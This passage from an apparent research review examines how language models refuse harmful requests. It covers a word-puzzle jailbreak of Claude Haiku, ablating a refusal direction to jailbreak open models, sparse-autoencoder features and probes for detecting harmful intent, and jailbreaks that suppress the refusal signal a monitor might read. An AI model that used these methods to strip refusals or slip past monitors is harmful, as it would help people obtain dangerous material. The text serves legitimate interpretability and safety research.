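Lindsey and colleagues studied a jailbreak that hid the name of a weapon in a word puzzle. Haiku solved the puzzle, wrote a sentence of harmful material and then refused to continue. When asked directly, it refused immediately. In the graph for the direct request, features for the weapon and features for making things together activated the features for harmful requests and refusal.

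The graph suggested that Haiku had not identified the weapon before it wrote the name, even though it solved the puzzle. Separate features each promoted a part of the word and no feature represented the whole, so the refusal features had nothing to respond to until Haiku had written it.

This doesn't explain why Haiku failed to refuse immediately afterwards. The graph couldn't show why the refusal features stayed inactive, because it includes only active features. The team compared the jailbreak with the direct request and proposed that Haiku had not yet combined the weapon with the request to make something. They tested this by activating a feature for making the weapon just after Haiku wrote the weapon's name, at ten times the level that the feature reached later in the reply. The probability that the next token was "I", which starts a refusal, rose from almost zero to 85%.

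They also tried features that respond to the weapon in general. At the most effective strength tested, these raised the probability of a refusal to only 6%. This is a matched control because both interventions concern the same weapon, but only one involves making it. The result shows that pushing the model strongly towards the topic is not enough to cause a refusal.

The late refusal exposed a more serious problem with the graph. According to the graph, features that mark the start of a new sentence helped produce "However", the word that began Haiku's refusal. When the team set those features to zero and held the attention patterns fixed, as the graph does, Haiku still refused, but more directly, with an 81% probability of starting with "I". When they set the features to zero and let the attention patterns change in response, Haiku kept complying, with a 98% probability of a word that continued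 the instructions.

The second version is closer to how the model normally runs, and it gave the opposite outcome. The new-sentence features evidently matter because they change where the model attends. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs leave out this key mechanism. They also predicted that a prompt discouraging Haiku from ending its first sentence would delay the refusal, which can be tested without access to the model's internals. Such a prompt did make the jailbreak somewhat more effective.

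The case study therefore supports one step well, the model's failure to combine the weapon with the request to make it. It identifies the new-sentence features as important without explaining how they work. The team chose its cases from the minority of prompts on which tracing worked and presents them as existence proofs, so they are not evidence about jailbreaks in general. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, go further, saying that the analysis of the jailbreak reaches no definitive explanation.

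### How an intervention can mislead

Experiments on the original model can still give the wrong answer, in part because they can push activations outside their normal range. Lindsey and colleagues met this problem when they studied how Haiku declines questions it cannot answer. Their graph included features for unfamiliar names, which were active when Haiku declined a question about an invented person. Activating these features in a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan should have made Haiku decline, but at up to 20 times the normal strength, the model's output broke down before it declined. Many of their interventions on these circuits needed high strengths, which they take as a sign that the features capture only part of the mechanism.

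Patching can also activate a pathway that the model does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues (2023), whose experiment Lin and Liu cite, showed how this happens. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 4 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 on all ordinary prompts, but the model would refuse if it rose above 1. The model's normal refusals come from elsewhere in the network.

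A researcher tests the direction (0.71, 0.71), which weights the two numbers equally. The harmful prompt (4, 0) has a component of 2.8 along this direction, and the harmless prompt (0, 0) has a component of 0. Patching the harmful prompt's component into the harmless prompt gives (2, 2), and the model refuses because the second number is now above 1. The first number has no effect on the output and the second never varies between prompts, yet the patch makes the direction appear to carry the decision to refuse.

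Removing the direction might not reveal the mistake. Ablation changes the harmful prompt's activation from (4, 0) to (2, −2), and the model may stop refusing if a negative second number discourages refusal as much as a positive one encourages it. The direction then passes both the addition and removal tests, even though the model's own refusals never went through it. Patching the two numbers separately does reveal the mistake. Patching the first has no effect because later layers ignore it, and patching the second has no effect because it replaces 0 with 0.

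Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that this criterion is too strict, because some sensible explanations would also count as illusions. They attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how the experiments were trained and evaluated. The two groups disagree about how often the problem arises and how to diagnose it, not about the arithmetic of the two-number example.

Backup components cause the reverse error, in which ablating an important component changes little, as with the left detector in the earlier imaginary model. This happened in exploratory experiments that preceded the 2024 paper on the refusal direction. The experiments identified a set of attention heads that could induce refusal, but ablating those heads on a harmful prompt, or replacing their outputs with outputs from a harmless prompt, did not stop the model refusing. Subtracting the average refusal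 signal that the heads produced did stop it.

These results are compatible if other components write a similar signal, because subtracting the signal cancels some of their contributions too. This could be why Arditi and colleagues had more success intervening on a direction than researchers usually have intervening on a few components.

### Controls for size, dose and direction of change

A large enough disturbance will change almost any behaviour, so researchers need to compare an intervention with an unrelated change of the same size. For steering, this means adding a random direction scaled to the same length as the refusal direction. If the random direction also makes the model refuse harmless requests, the effect has little to do with the refusal direction in particular.

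A random direction is often a poor control for ablation, because ablating it may remove almost nothing. In a space with *d* dimensions, an activation's component along a random direction is typically about 1/√*d* of the activation's length. Suppose an activation has 4,096 numbers, a length of 100, and a component of 30 along the refusal direction. Ablating the refusal direction moves the activation by 30, while ablating a random direction moves it by about 100/64, or 1.6. The random ablation would probably have no effect even if any disturbance of size 30 would change refusal. A fairer control would move the activation by 30 in a random direction.

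Testing an intervention at several strengths shows whether its effect appears within the normal range of activation. Researchers can measure the component along the refusal direction on ordinary harmful prompts, then add the direction in steps and note where the component leaves that range. A refusal rate that rises steadily within the range is better evidence than one that jumps at ten times the normal level. Testing several strengths also helps to interpret a null result. The failure of the general weapon features in Haiku is more informative because Lindsey and colleagues tried many strengths, up to 50 times normal, instead of just one.

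Adding a direction and removing it can also give different results because they test different properties, and many studies only add. In an informal check posted online in 2026, an independent researcher tested whether one direction could be used to detect a behaviour, steer it and silence it, where silencing meant that ablating the direction made the behaviour less frequent.

The check covered refusal and sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear, in four model families. It extracted directions by two methods. One was the difference of averages, as in Arditi and colleagues' work. The other was logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear classifier. Steering worked in every case, with a larger dose producing a larger change, but silencing often failed. The cases reported in detail were:

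| Model and behaviour | Does the difference of averages silence it? | Does the logistic-regression direction silence it? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma-2, refusal | No, refusal rose by 3 points | Yes |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Yes | No |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | No | No, at three of four saved versions of the model |

The proposed explanation is that a difference of averages can mix the direction the model uses with something that accompanies it, such as formality or sentence length. Steering along the mixture still works because it includes some of the right direction, but ablating it supposedly removes the confound and leaves most of what the model uses. To test this, the researcher removed the main source of variation within each group of prompts and recomputed the direction. Ablating the new direction lowered refusal by 17 points on Gemma-2.

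The improvement is informative, but the explanation is incomplete. As the first worked example showed, ablating a difference of averages removes every difference between the two groups' averages, on the prompts and at the position used to compute it, so a confound alone can't leave a gap between them. Something else must sustain the behaviour, such as variation between individual prompts or later layers that rebuild the signal. The researcher mentions the second possibility as a limitation.

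The researcher reports that every direction detected its behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91, but also lists 0.49, which is chance level, for the difference of averages on Mistral. That direction may have failed to silence refusal because it never captured the difference between the groups. The researcher also proposed a rule for predicting which version of a direction will silence a behaviour, and reports that it separated the 17 directions that worked from the five that did not. But the rule's threshold was set using the same 22 cases, so this was not a test on new data.

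The informal check doesn't refute the 2024 result. Llama-3 passed with both methods, and Arditi and colleagues chose each model's direction from many candidates by how well it performed, while the check covers only one reported layer for each case. Still, it is a reason to run the ablation every time. Researchers who compute a difference of averages at a convenient layer and only steer with it cannot assume that the model's refusals depend on it.

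### Features that matter only when others are gone

Prakash and colleagues studied backup components in refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. At each layer, they collected the sparse-autoencoder features most closely aligned with the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues' method produces. For each harmful prompt, they enlarged the collection until ablating all of it made the model comply. They then filtered the features in blocks of five, keeping only the blocks that substantially changed the probability that the reply would begin with "I".

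Many of the surviving features were not active on the prompts for which they seemed to matter. When the team left these inactive features out of the ablation, far fewer prompts succeeded as jailbreaks, even though ablating an inactive feature should do nothing, since there is nothing to remove.

| | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Features kept | 2,538 | 110 |
| Of these, inactive | 1,656 | 77 |
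| Jailbroken when the team ablated the whole set, of 861 prompts | about 280 | about 600 |
| Jailbroken when the team left out the inactive features | 103 | 372 |
| Jailbroken by ablating equally many random active features | 5 | 0 |

The first jailbreak figure for each model comes from a published rate, 33% for Gemma and 70% for Llama. Before any ablation, 4 prompts apparently got past Gemma's refusals and 71 got past Llama's, though the paper's table seems to mix counts with fractions.

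Prakash and colleagues conclude that ablating the active features causes inactive ones to switch on and take over, which researchers call the hydra effect. If they are right, ablating features one at a time will underestimate how many contribute to refusal. The control with random features helps to show that the choice of features matters, but it matches only the number of features, not the size of the change to the activation. A random set that changes the activation less would be less likely to cause a jailbreak anyway.

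The evidence that the backup features respond to harm is weaker. In Llama, 74% of them became active on formatting tokens after the ablation, and about 97% of those did so on the token that opens every text. These models read from left to right, so a feature that activates on the first token cannot be responding there to a harmful request that comes later. The ablation may instead have disturbed an activation that all later positions read from, and the extra features may be part of that disturbance.

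Some of the features are connected to refusal, at least in Gemma. When the team raised their activation on the first token of harmless requests, Gemma described meditation as potentially harmful, and when they raised it further, as illegal. Llama produced garbled text containing the word "no". The team interprets this as a possible tendency towards refusal, but damage to the model would produce similar output.

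The two models also differed in how concentrated their refusal features were. A further search, using a classifier that takes account of pairs of features, added features to each model's set. In Llama, ablating only the added features jailbroke 330 of the 372 prompts tested and also reduced the activity of most of the original features. In Gemma, ablating only the added features jailbroke just 8. Llama therefore seems to have more than one set of features whose removal disables refusal, but the sets depend on each other and are not separate mechanisms. Since the search began with features aligned with the refusal direction, it could have missed a mechanism unrelated to that direction.

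### What remains of a single direction

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) searched for other refusal directions using gradient descent instead of a difference of averages. They optimized each direction so that ablating it made the model answer harmful requests but left its replies to harmless requests almost unchanged, while adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. They found several such directions in the same model.

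They also found regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every weighted sum of a few basic directions in which no weight is negative. If **r₁** and **r₂** are the basic directions, then 0.6**r₁** + 0.8**r₂** also controls refusal, as does any other mixture between them. The opposite of **r₁** lies outside the cone. Lindsey and colleagues cite this result as consistent with the several groups of refusal features in Haiku.

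Two directions in a cone can be perpendicular without being independent mechanisms, because the model's layers are not linear. Ablating **r₁** at an early layer may change how much of **r₂** appears later. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore use a stricter criterion, which requires that ablating either direction leave the activation's alignment with the other unchanged throughout the network. They report refusal directions that meet it, which is better evidence of separate mechanisms than perpendicularity alone.

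Unlike a difference of averages, the search looks for any direction that produces the desired effects, so it could find one that exploits a dormant route, as in the two-number example. The condition on harmless replies rules out directions that damage the model generally, but not directions that act through a route ordinary prompts never use. The search therefore shows that many directions can control refusal, but not that the model uses all of them when it refuses an ordinary request.

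These studies don't overturn the main result that Arditi and colleagues reported, but they show that the refusal direction is neither the only one that can switch refusal on or off nor the whole mechanism. In Haiku, features for particular dangers feed into features for harmful requests, which feed into features for refusal. In the open models, many features align with the refusal direction, and ablating it removes their shared component.

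The phrase "a single direction" still accurately describes an intervention that works. Researchers have not settled whether it also describes a bottleneck, a point that every refusal has to pass through. One test would be to ablate the 2024 direction throughout a model and see whether any of the independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found can still make the model refuse. If one can, refusal has a route that does not depend on the original direction. Researchers would then have to check whether ordinary harmful prompts activate that route at a strength within its normal range.

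## Comparison with prompting, fine-tuning and simple classifiers

Ablating the refusal direction gets a model to answer requests it would otherwise decline. Jailbreak prompts and fine-tuning (training the model further on chosen examples) can do the same. Researchers can use these alternatives as baselines, or points of comparison, for a new method. What the comparison can show depends on what they have claimed.

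Researchers may claim that an internal method is useful, meaning that it helps someone do a task better or with fewer resources, or that a mechanistic explanation is true. Either claim can be true without the other. For example, a correct account of refusal may be no use to a developer who wants fewer refusals and can get them by fine-tuning. A probe may catch every attack on a benchmark even if its builders are wrong about what it responds to.

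| Baseline | What it tests about usefulness | What it tests about the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the prompt | Whether steering controls the model better than asking does | Almost nothing |
| Fine-tuning on the same data | Whether editing activations works better than training | Almost nothing |
| A linear probe on the activations | Whether a more elaborate internal method detects anything better | Whether the proposed features hold the information that the activations hold |
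| A classifier that sees only the text | Whether a monitor needs access to the model's internals | Whether the evidence goes beyond vocabulary or length |
| A reader who sees only the prompt | Whether the explanation adds to what people could guess | Whether its predictions were surprising enough to count as evidence |

The first two rows are marked "almost nothing" because an instruction, like any other text, affects a model through its activations. If a model refuses more when told to be more cautious, that result is compatible with any account of how it refuses.

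The reader in the last row can be a person or another language model. Anyone who read the request for a bleach-and-ammonia advertisement would guess that Haiku refused it because the mixture is dangerous, so a graph that contains features for danger adds little to what the reader already believed. Suppressing the harmful-request features made Haiku write something like a public safety announcement, which is better evidence for the graph because few readers would have predicted it.

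### An argument about the refusal direction

Researchers argued about baselines when the refusal direction first became public in 2024. Sceptics did not think ablating it improved on existing ways of removing refusal, so they saw no reason to trust the techniques or the account of the model behind it. They thought the main advantage of studying a practical problem was that well-tuned methods already existed for comparison. They argued that someone who simply wanted to remove refusal would carefully tune a fine-tuning procedure, compare it with the alternatives and probably not choose to ablate a direction. They would have been impressed if ablation had beaten the best existing jailbreaks on a standard benchmark under the same assumptions, and they also wanted new methods tested against the most similar existing ones.

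Defenders replied that the choice of topic was itself some evidence. A researcher who looks for anything interpretable will find something, but this team had picked one of a fairly small number of practically important behaviours and got a result. They also said that ablation can jailbreak a model with 70 billion parameters in minutes without any training, though they admitted that they had not benchmarked this properly. One defender argued more generally that doing something difficult and new on a real system shows that a theory is real enough to be useful, even if it is not quite right.

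Open-source developers later published more than 2,000 "abliterated" models, made with a variant of the technique. A supervisor of the original work counted this as beating baselines on at least one measure, but acknowledged that the technique might be a bit worse than fine-tuning. Its popularity is decent evidence that it helps people with little computing power, but good libraries and tutorials probably also contributed to that popularity, which doesn't show how the technique compares with baselines at equal effort.

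The sceptics' complaint about usefulness was fair, but it does not justify their doubts about the explanation. Even if fine-tuning removes refusal more thoroughly, ablating one direction still removed most refusals in 13 models, and that needs explaining. The explanation would be in doubt if an unrelated change of the same size worked as well, which the controls described in the previous section can test. The sceptics have a stronger case about selection, because researchers choose which applications to report. Comparison with a strong baseline makes it harder to mistake an easy task for an achievement.

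### What makes a comparison fair

Both methods in a comparison should use the same labelled data and be scored in the same way. If one method made it possible to clean the data, the other should get the cleaned data too. The comparison would be misleading if it scored ablation by the absence of refusal phrases but fine-tuning by how harmful the replies were.

Equal tuning effort is harder to arrange, because researchers know their own method best and want it to succeed. If they try ten settings for their method and one for the baseline, part of their method's lead will be luck, as with the best of the 20 useless probes described earlier. The baseline may also be a weak version of its kind, which is harder for a reader to notice than a missing baseline. The work done before the experiment matters too. A sparse autoencoder takes a lot of compute to train before anyone can build a detector on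 it, whereas a probe needs only recorded activations and labels.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful intent in prompts with unfamiliar jailbreaks. The team had put a lot of work into autoencoders. Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check them against, but the team reasoned that if autoencoders would eventually help with harder problems, they should already make something new possible.

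They labelled prompts by what the user wanted, regardless of the model's reply, so a successful jailbreak still counted as harmful. The detectors used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a chat model with 9 billion parameters.

| | Training prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), an over-refusal benchmark, an internal chat dataset |
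| Jailbreaks added to harmful requests | Three role-play prompts and one adversarial suffix | Two other jailbreaks |
| Harmless tasks wrapped around alarming text | Count the words; ignore one item in a list | Repeat the text in capitals; list synonyms |
| Number of prompts | 4,046, plus 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

The harmless wrappers are matched controls. For example, "How many words are in the following text?" followed by a request for a bomb recipe keeps the alarming vocabulary but asks only for a word count, so a detector that responds to vocabulary alone will wrongly flag it.

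Smith and colleagues compared a dense probe, which uses every number in the activation, with sparse probes, which use only a few autoencoder features. They expected the dense probe to do better on familiar prompts and the sparse probes to do better on new ones, because a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts is less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

The dense probe performed best on both, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the new ones. A probe on a single feature could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features fitted it and did well on held-out prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Fine-tuning the autoencoders on chat transcripts closed only about half of the gap.

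A further experiment suggests that the autoencoders had lost some of the relevant information. The team trained a dense probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation instead of on the activation itself. Performance fell by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on new ones, or 0.039 with the fine-tuned autoencoder. This probe can use every feature at once, so limiting the number of features cannot explain the drop.

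The dense probe scored 0.999, so the experiment could show that the autoencoders were worse but had almost no room to show that they were better. A harder test would have been fairer to them, and Smith and colleagues caution against drawing confident conclusions about other new distributions.

The near-perfect score is also surprising because Wang and colleagues' probes missed most of AdvBench. AUROC does not depend on a classification threshold, which may explain some of the difference. The training data probably explain more, since Smith and colleagues included jailbreaks and harmless wrappers and removed formatting differences between HarmBench and Alpaca.

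The one clearly positive result for the autoencoders was that they helped find some of those differences. One of the features that best separated the two datasets responded to question marks, and the team then noticed that only Alpaca contained questions. Cleaning the data improved both kinds of probe, so the autoencoders also contributed to the dense probe's score.

### Whether the result counts against the features

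Smith and colleagues list possible reasons for the failure and guess that several contributed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would not isolate it. The autoencoders may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. They may also represent misleading cues as cleanly as meaningful ones, in which case nothing would make a sparse probe favor the meaningful ones.

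Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected to treating the result as a test of autoencoders. He expected that even an autoencoder that perfectly separated activations into human-understandable features might not yield probes that transfer much better. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which was worth testing but which he had seen no strong reason to expect. He also considers a probe a competitor to interpretability when researchers use it only as a classifier and ignore the direction it finds. In his view, when such a probe performs better, this lowers the value of interpretability in general for that task, not of autoencoders in particular.

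A member of the DeepMind team replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so there is less practical reason to use autoencoders if a simple probe does it better. He would have accepted a small performance gap, but a large one suggested to him that either harmful intent is not one of the model's true concepts or the autoencoders had failed to learn it.

Marks is right that the comparison between sparse and dense probes is weak evidence about whether individual features are real. Another commenter pointed out that if the model's concept differs slightly from the one used to label the dataset, a feature could capture the model's concept exactly and still classify the dataset imperfectly. The experiment on reconstructions is harder to dismiss, because it shows that the autoencoder loses some of the information in the activations that helps recognise harmful intent in new prompts.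 Any explanation of refusal based on autoencoder features alone has to allow for that loss.

After this result and similar ones elsewhere, the DeepMind team gave lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders. The team called the probing results disheartening but said they did not justify the change by themselves. Other groups had found autoencoders no better than baselines for steering models or removing knowledge from them, and the successes seemed to come from narrow or contrived tasks. The team still expected autoencoders to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, but suspected that the field had invested too much in them.

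### The same question on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported one of those similar results. It compared autoencoder probes with five standard classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline had appeared on a front page. Two researchers worked on both this study and DeepMind's, so the studies are not entirely independent.

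To keep the comparison fair, they asked whether adding autoencoder probes would help someone who already has the standard methods. They call this the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, the person picks the method with the best validation score, and only that method's test score counts. In the invented example below, which has two datasets, each pair of numbers gives the validation score and then the test score.

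| Dataset | Best standard method | Autoencoder probe | Method the person picks | Change in test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, 0.89 | 0.88, 0.91 | Standard | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80, 0.82 | 0.83, 0.80 | Autoencoder | −0.02 |

Adding the autoencoder as an option lowers the average test score by 0.01. A researcher who chose methods by their test scores would use the autoencoder for dataset 1 and the standard method for dataset 2, and would report an average gain of 0.01.

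With plenty of balanced training data, the procedure picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in ways that should favour a classifier built from meaningful concepts. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half the labels. Flipped labels also make the validation data unreliable, so in that test they compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression. None of these changes gave the autoencoder probes a meaningful average advantage.

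The autoencoder probes also did worse on average than logistic regression on eight datasets whose test prompts differed from the training prompts. One task was to recognise the phrase "living room". A single feature did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French sentences because it did not respond to the French phrase. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", had been accurate for the text researchers had looked at. A feature labelled "harmful request" could fail in the same way when a user switches language, and nobody could tell this from the label.

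The study also shows that the comparison depends heavily on the strength of the baseline. Researchers at Anthropic had reported in 2024 that autoencoder probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting biology-related misuse. Their autoencoder probe used each feature's highest value across the prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues' main probes used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues also used the highest values on 60 of their datasets, the share of datasets on which the autoencoder probe won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

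The ordinary probes in that comparison used only the last token. The Anthropic team had pooled its ordinary probe's input by taking the highest value of each number in the activation across tokens, but this works badly because individual numbers seldom represent anything on their own. When Kantamneni and colleagues trained a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the autoencoder's share of wins fell to 8.7%, from about 12 of the 60 datasets to about 5. Most of its apparent advantage had come from using the whole prompt.

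The same thing happened with finding faults in datasets. One autoencoder feature suggested that many sentences in a well-known grammar dataset were mislabelled, and another showed that machine-written texts in a second dataset tended to end in a full stop. Logistic regression could also reveal both problems, but the team tried it only after finding them with autoencoders. The result is therefore weaker evidence that logistic regression would have revealed the problems to someone who was not already looking for them.

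Kantamneni and colleagues regard their study as one piece of evidence about autoencoders and not as conclusive. They accept that more work might have improved the autoencoder probes, and ask researchers to put equal effort into the baselines.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Detection is one use of features. Steering is another, and there the obvious rival is to ask the model for what one wants. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives a model an ordinary instruction, such as "Write a poem", and tries to make the reply include a chosen concept, such as baseball. A language model then rates each reply from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratings:

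score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

A reply rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. A reply with a zero on any rating scores zero, so mentioning baseball in every line can't make up for garbled English.

In AxBench's prompting baseline, another language model writes an instruction to always bring in the concept. Its fine-tuning baseline uses LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Wu and colleagues found that prompting worked much better than anything else and that even simple baselines beat steering with autoencoder features.

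Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this understated the autoencoders' performance. Steering with their features came close to the LoRA score but remained behind prompting, a more modest result than the subtitle's claim that autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines". They also changed several things at once.

| | AxBench | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Where the features' labels come from | A language model's descriptions, published on the website Neuronpedia | Tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts |
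| Which features they steer | Features with published labels | Up to 50 well-matched features per forum |
| Steering strength | One value for all features | A separate value for each feature |
| Active features per token | More | About 10 |

To label features, Jørgensen and Hansen looked for ones that were active in posts with a given tag, such as "baseball", and seldom active in others. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and kept features that a separate score predicted would steer well. Sparsity and this score mattered little, so the new labels and the individual strengths more likely caused the improvement, though Jørgensen and Hansen did not isolate how much each contributed.

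The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks, because the LoRA score was measured on the original benchmark's concepts. The new concepts seem to be easier, since prompting also scored higher on them, and fine-tuning might have too. Choosing the best-matched features makes the task easier still. The result shows that some features steer well, but that doesn't help someone who needs to steer a particular concept with no good feature. Jørgensen and Hansen did guard against over-tuning by keeping one of the two layers and four of the 11 forums out of development.

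Their stronger result is that labels based on observation predicted the effects of steering. They chose most of their features by correlation, from the posts in which a feature was active, yet steering along those features tended to produce the topic in the label. On the rating for including the concept, the gap between steering and prompting mostly closed. Jørgensen and Hansen go further and treat successful steering as confirming the "ground truth" of a label. That is too strong, because a direction can push a model towards a topic without being what the model uses to represent it.

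They also argue that prompting is hard to beat because developers train models to follow prompts, and that steering is less attractive in products because it damages the model in a controlled way. They see steering as valuable to researchers who want to know whether a label is right. Separating practical use from research use is reasonable, and AxBench measures only practical use. None of the concepts in the 2026 test involved refusal or harm, so the test doesn't directly show whether refusal features would do better.

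### Measuring progress by proxy tasks

Results like these contributed to a broader change at Google DeepMind. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, describes a move away from the ambition of fully reverse-engineering a model. The team now aims to work directly on problems that matter for advanced AI going well, to choose those where its skills give it an advantage, and to measure progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can test now in place of goals they cannot yet test. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda emphasises tasks that address safety problems in today's models.

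Google DeepMind recommends that researchers begin with prompting, steering, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and use more complicated or new methods only where those have failed. This advice is based on experience with internal measures of success. An autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately, with few active features and plausible labels, and still do worse than a probe at its intended task. Testing both on a proxy task reveals this, and gives researchers with different theories a result they can agree on.

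Joshi and colleagues reply that the pragmatic criterion assumes what it tries to avoid. They argue that success on a proxy is informative only if its cause also holds outside the proxy, so researchers need to rule out other internal explanations under which a method would succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. They cite model edits that stop working when the prompt is paraphrased, and the autoencoder probes that failed on shifted data. They grant that proxy success alone may be enough for exploration, but argue that for a safety-critical system, someone has to know why a method works in order to know when it will stop working.

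Joshi and colleagues' example of the autoencoder probes partly supports the other side, because a test on a practical task with a strong baseline exposed the probes' failure. They hold that their theory makes such failures predictable, but here they apply it only after the failure was found. The dense probe in DeepMind's test had no theoretical guarantee either, and it transferred almost perfectly. Joshi and colleagues also concede that sorting prompts into two classes requires much less certainty about the underlying features than editing individual facts does.

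But the dense probe's success is not a reason to expect the next probe to transfer. Fomin's probes and those of Wang and colleagues were also near-perfect on familiar data but did worse on new datasets. How good a proxy is seems to depend on which wrong explanations it rules out. A detector of alarming words would have passed on HarmBench and Alpaca but failed on harmless tasks wrapped around alarming text. Adding those tasks strengthened a weak proxy by letting it rule out a specific wrong explanation, which is most of what Joshi and colleagues ask for.

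*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly endorses the field's shift to proxies, warns that the more researchers optimise a proxy, the more it is likely to drift from the goal it stands for. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that the most important discoveries rarely come with a plan for how they will help, citing Newton and Darwin as examples. That is a fair argument for funding some research without an application in view, but it doesn't justify accepting a claim that a method is useful when nobody has compared it with the alternatives.

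Ablating the refusal direction has succeeded on a proxy task, removing refusal from open models, but this success would not automatically carry over to a related goal such as detecting jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal, so a monitor that read only the refusal direction could miss the attacks it was built to catch.

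## Measuring more than one outcome

Most experiments on refusal report how often a model declines harmful requests. An intervention can lower that rate by making the model answer usefully, but also by making it write nonsense, making it decline in words that the scoring method does not recognise, or damaging it so that it fails at every task. If a direction mediates refusal, suppressing it should produce useful answers and leave the model otherwise unchanged. Researchers cannot check this from the refusal rate alone.

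### What each measure misses

Here are five invented replies to someone who wants to read an ex-partner's email in secret.

| Reply | Judged by first word | Contains a stock refusal phrase | What a careful reader would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | Refusal | Yes | Refusal |
| B. "Reading her email would be illegal. Talk to her instead." | Unclear | No | Refusal |
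| C. "I cannot stress enough how easy this is", then working instructions | Refusal | Yes | Useful answer |
| D. "Sure! Just open her inbox and read it." | Compliance | No | Willing but useless answer |
| E. "Email the the inbox of of the" | Unclear | No | Nonsense |

A first-word score is the probability that the reply will begin with a word such as "I" or "Sorry". It takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write a reply, and it can detect changes too small to alter the reply. Prakash and colleagues used it to filter features, and Lindsey and colleagues used it to measure how close Haiku was to refusing. But it gets reply C wrong, and it misses anything that happens after the first word. For example, Haiku's response to the jailbreak began with harmful material and turned into a refusal a sentence later.

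Keyword matching searches the whole reply for stock phrases, so it also gets C wrong and counts B, D and E as non-refusals. A model judge (a language model or trained classifier that labels the reply) would probably get B and C right. The two methods disagree mostly on replies that refuse without apologising or apologise without refusing. Judges also need a definition of refusal, and they can disagree about a reply that gives half the answer, adds a warning or asks for more context. Researchers can see which method is wrong by reading a sample of the disagreements.

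Attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, separates C from E. It may count D as a success if the judge checks only for willingness. Over-refusal has to be measured on harmless prompts, often from XSTest, because a model that declines everything would have a perfect refusal rate on harmful ones. Researchers test general ability with standard tests of mathematics and knowledge, or by checking how much the model's next-word probabilities change on unrelated text. Multiple-choice tests can miss damage to longer writing, such as endless repetition, and a fluency rating can be high for a well-written answer that is wrong.

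The next table compares two invented interventions on the same model, tested on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

| Outcome | No intervention | Intervention X | Intervention Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Harmful requests answered usefully | 6 | 82 | 15 |
| Harmful requests given a useless or garbled answer | 4 | 8 | 75 |
| Harmless requests refused | 12 | 3 | 2 |
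| Score on a general knowledge test | 70% | 69% | 31% |

Both interventions remove 80 refusals, so both score 1 − 10/90 = 0.89 on the necessity measure described earlier. With X, 76 more harmful requests get a useful answer, and the model's general knowledge is almost unaffected. With Y, only nine more do, and the score on the knowledge test falls by more than half. Y may still have removed something necessary for refusal, but its effect is not specific to refusal.

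Arditi and colleagues could have told X from Y, because their classifier for unsafe content would have flagged few of Y's replies. They also gave the models standard ability tests after removing the direction. Scores fell on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods, but changed little on the other tests.

### A refusal score based on ten words

In *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, Zhang (2026) measured refusal before the model generated any text. The aim was to give each harmless instruction the refusal score of its harmful partner, using Qwen3-1.7B and 20 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. Zhang used ten pairs to choose up to eight attention heads and how strongly to change each one, then evaluated the result on the other ten. Zhang repeated this with eight random splits.

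The score is the average log-probability of five refusal words minus that of five compliance words:

- Refusal: I, Sorry, Unfortunately, Cannot, Can
- Compliance: Sure, Of, Here, Let, Certainly

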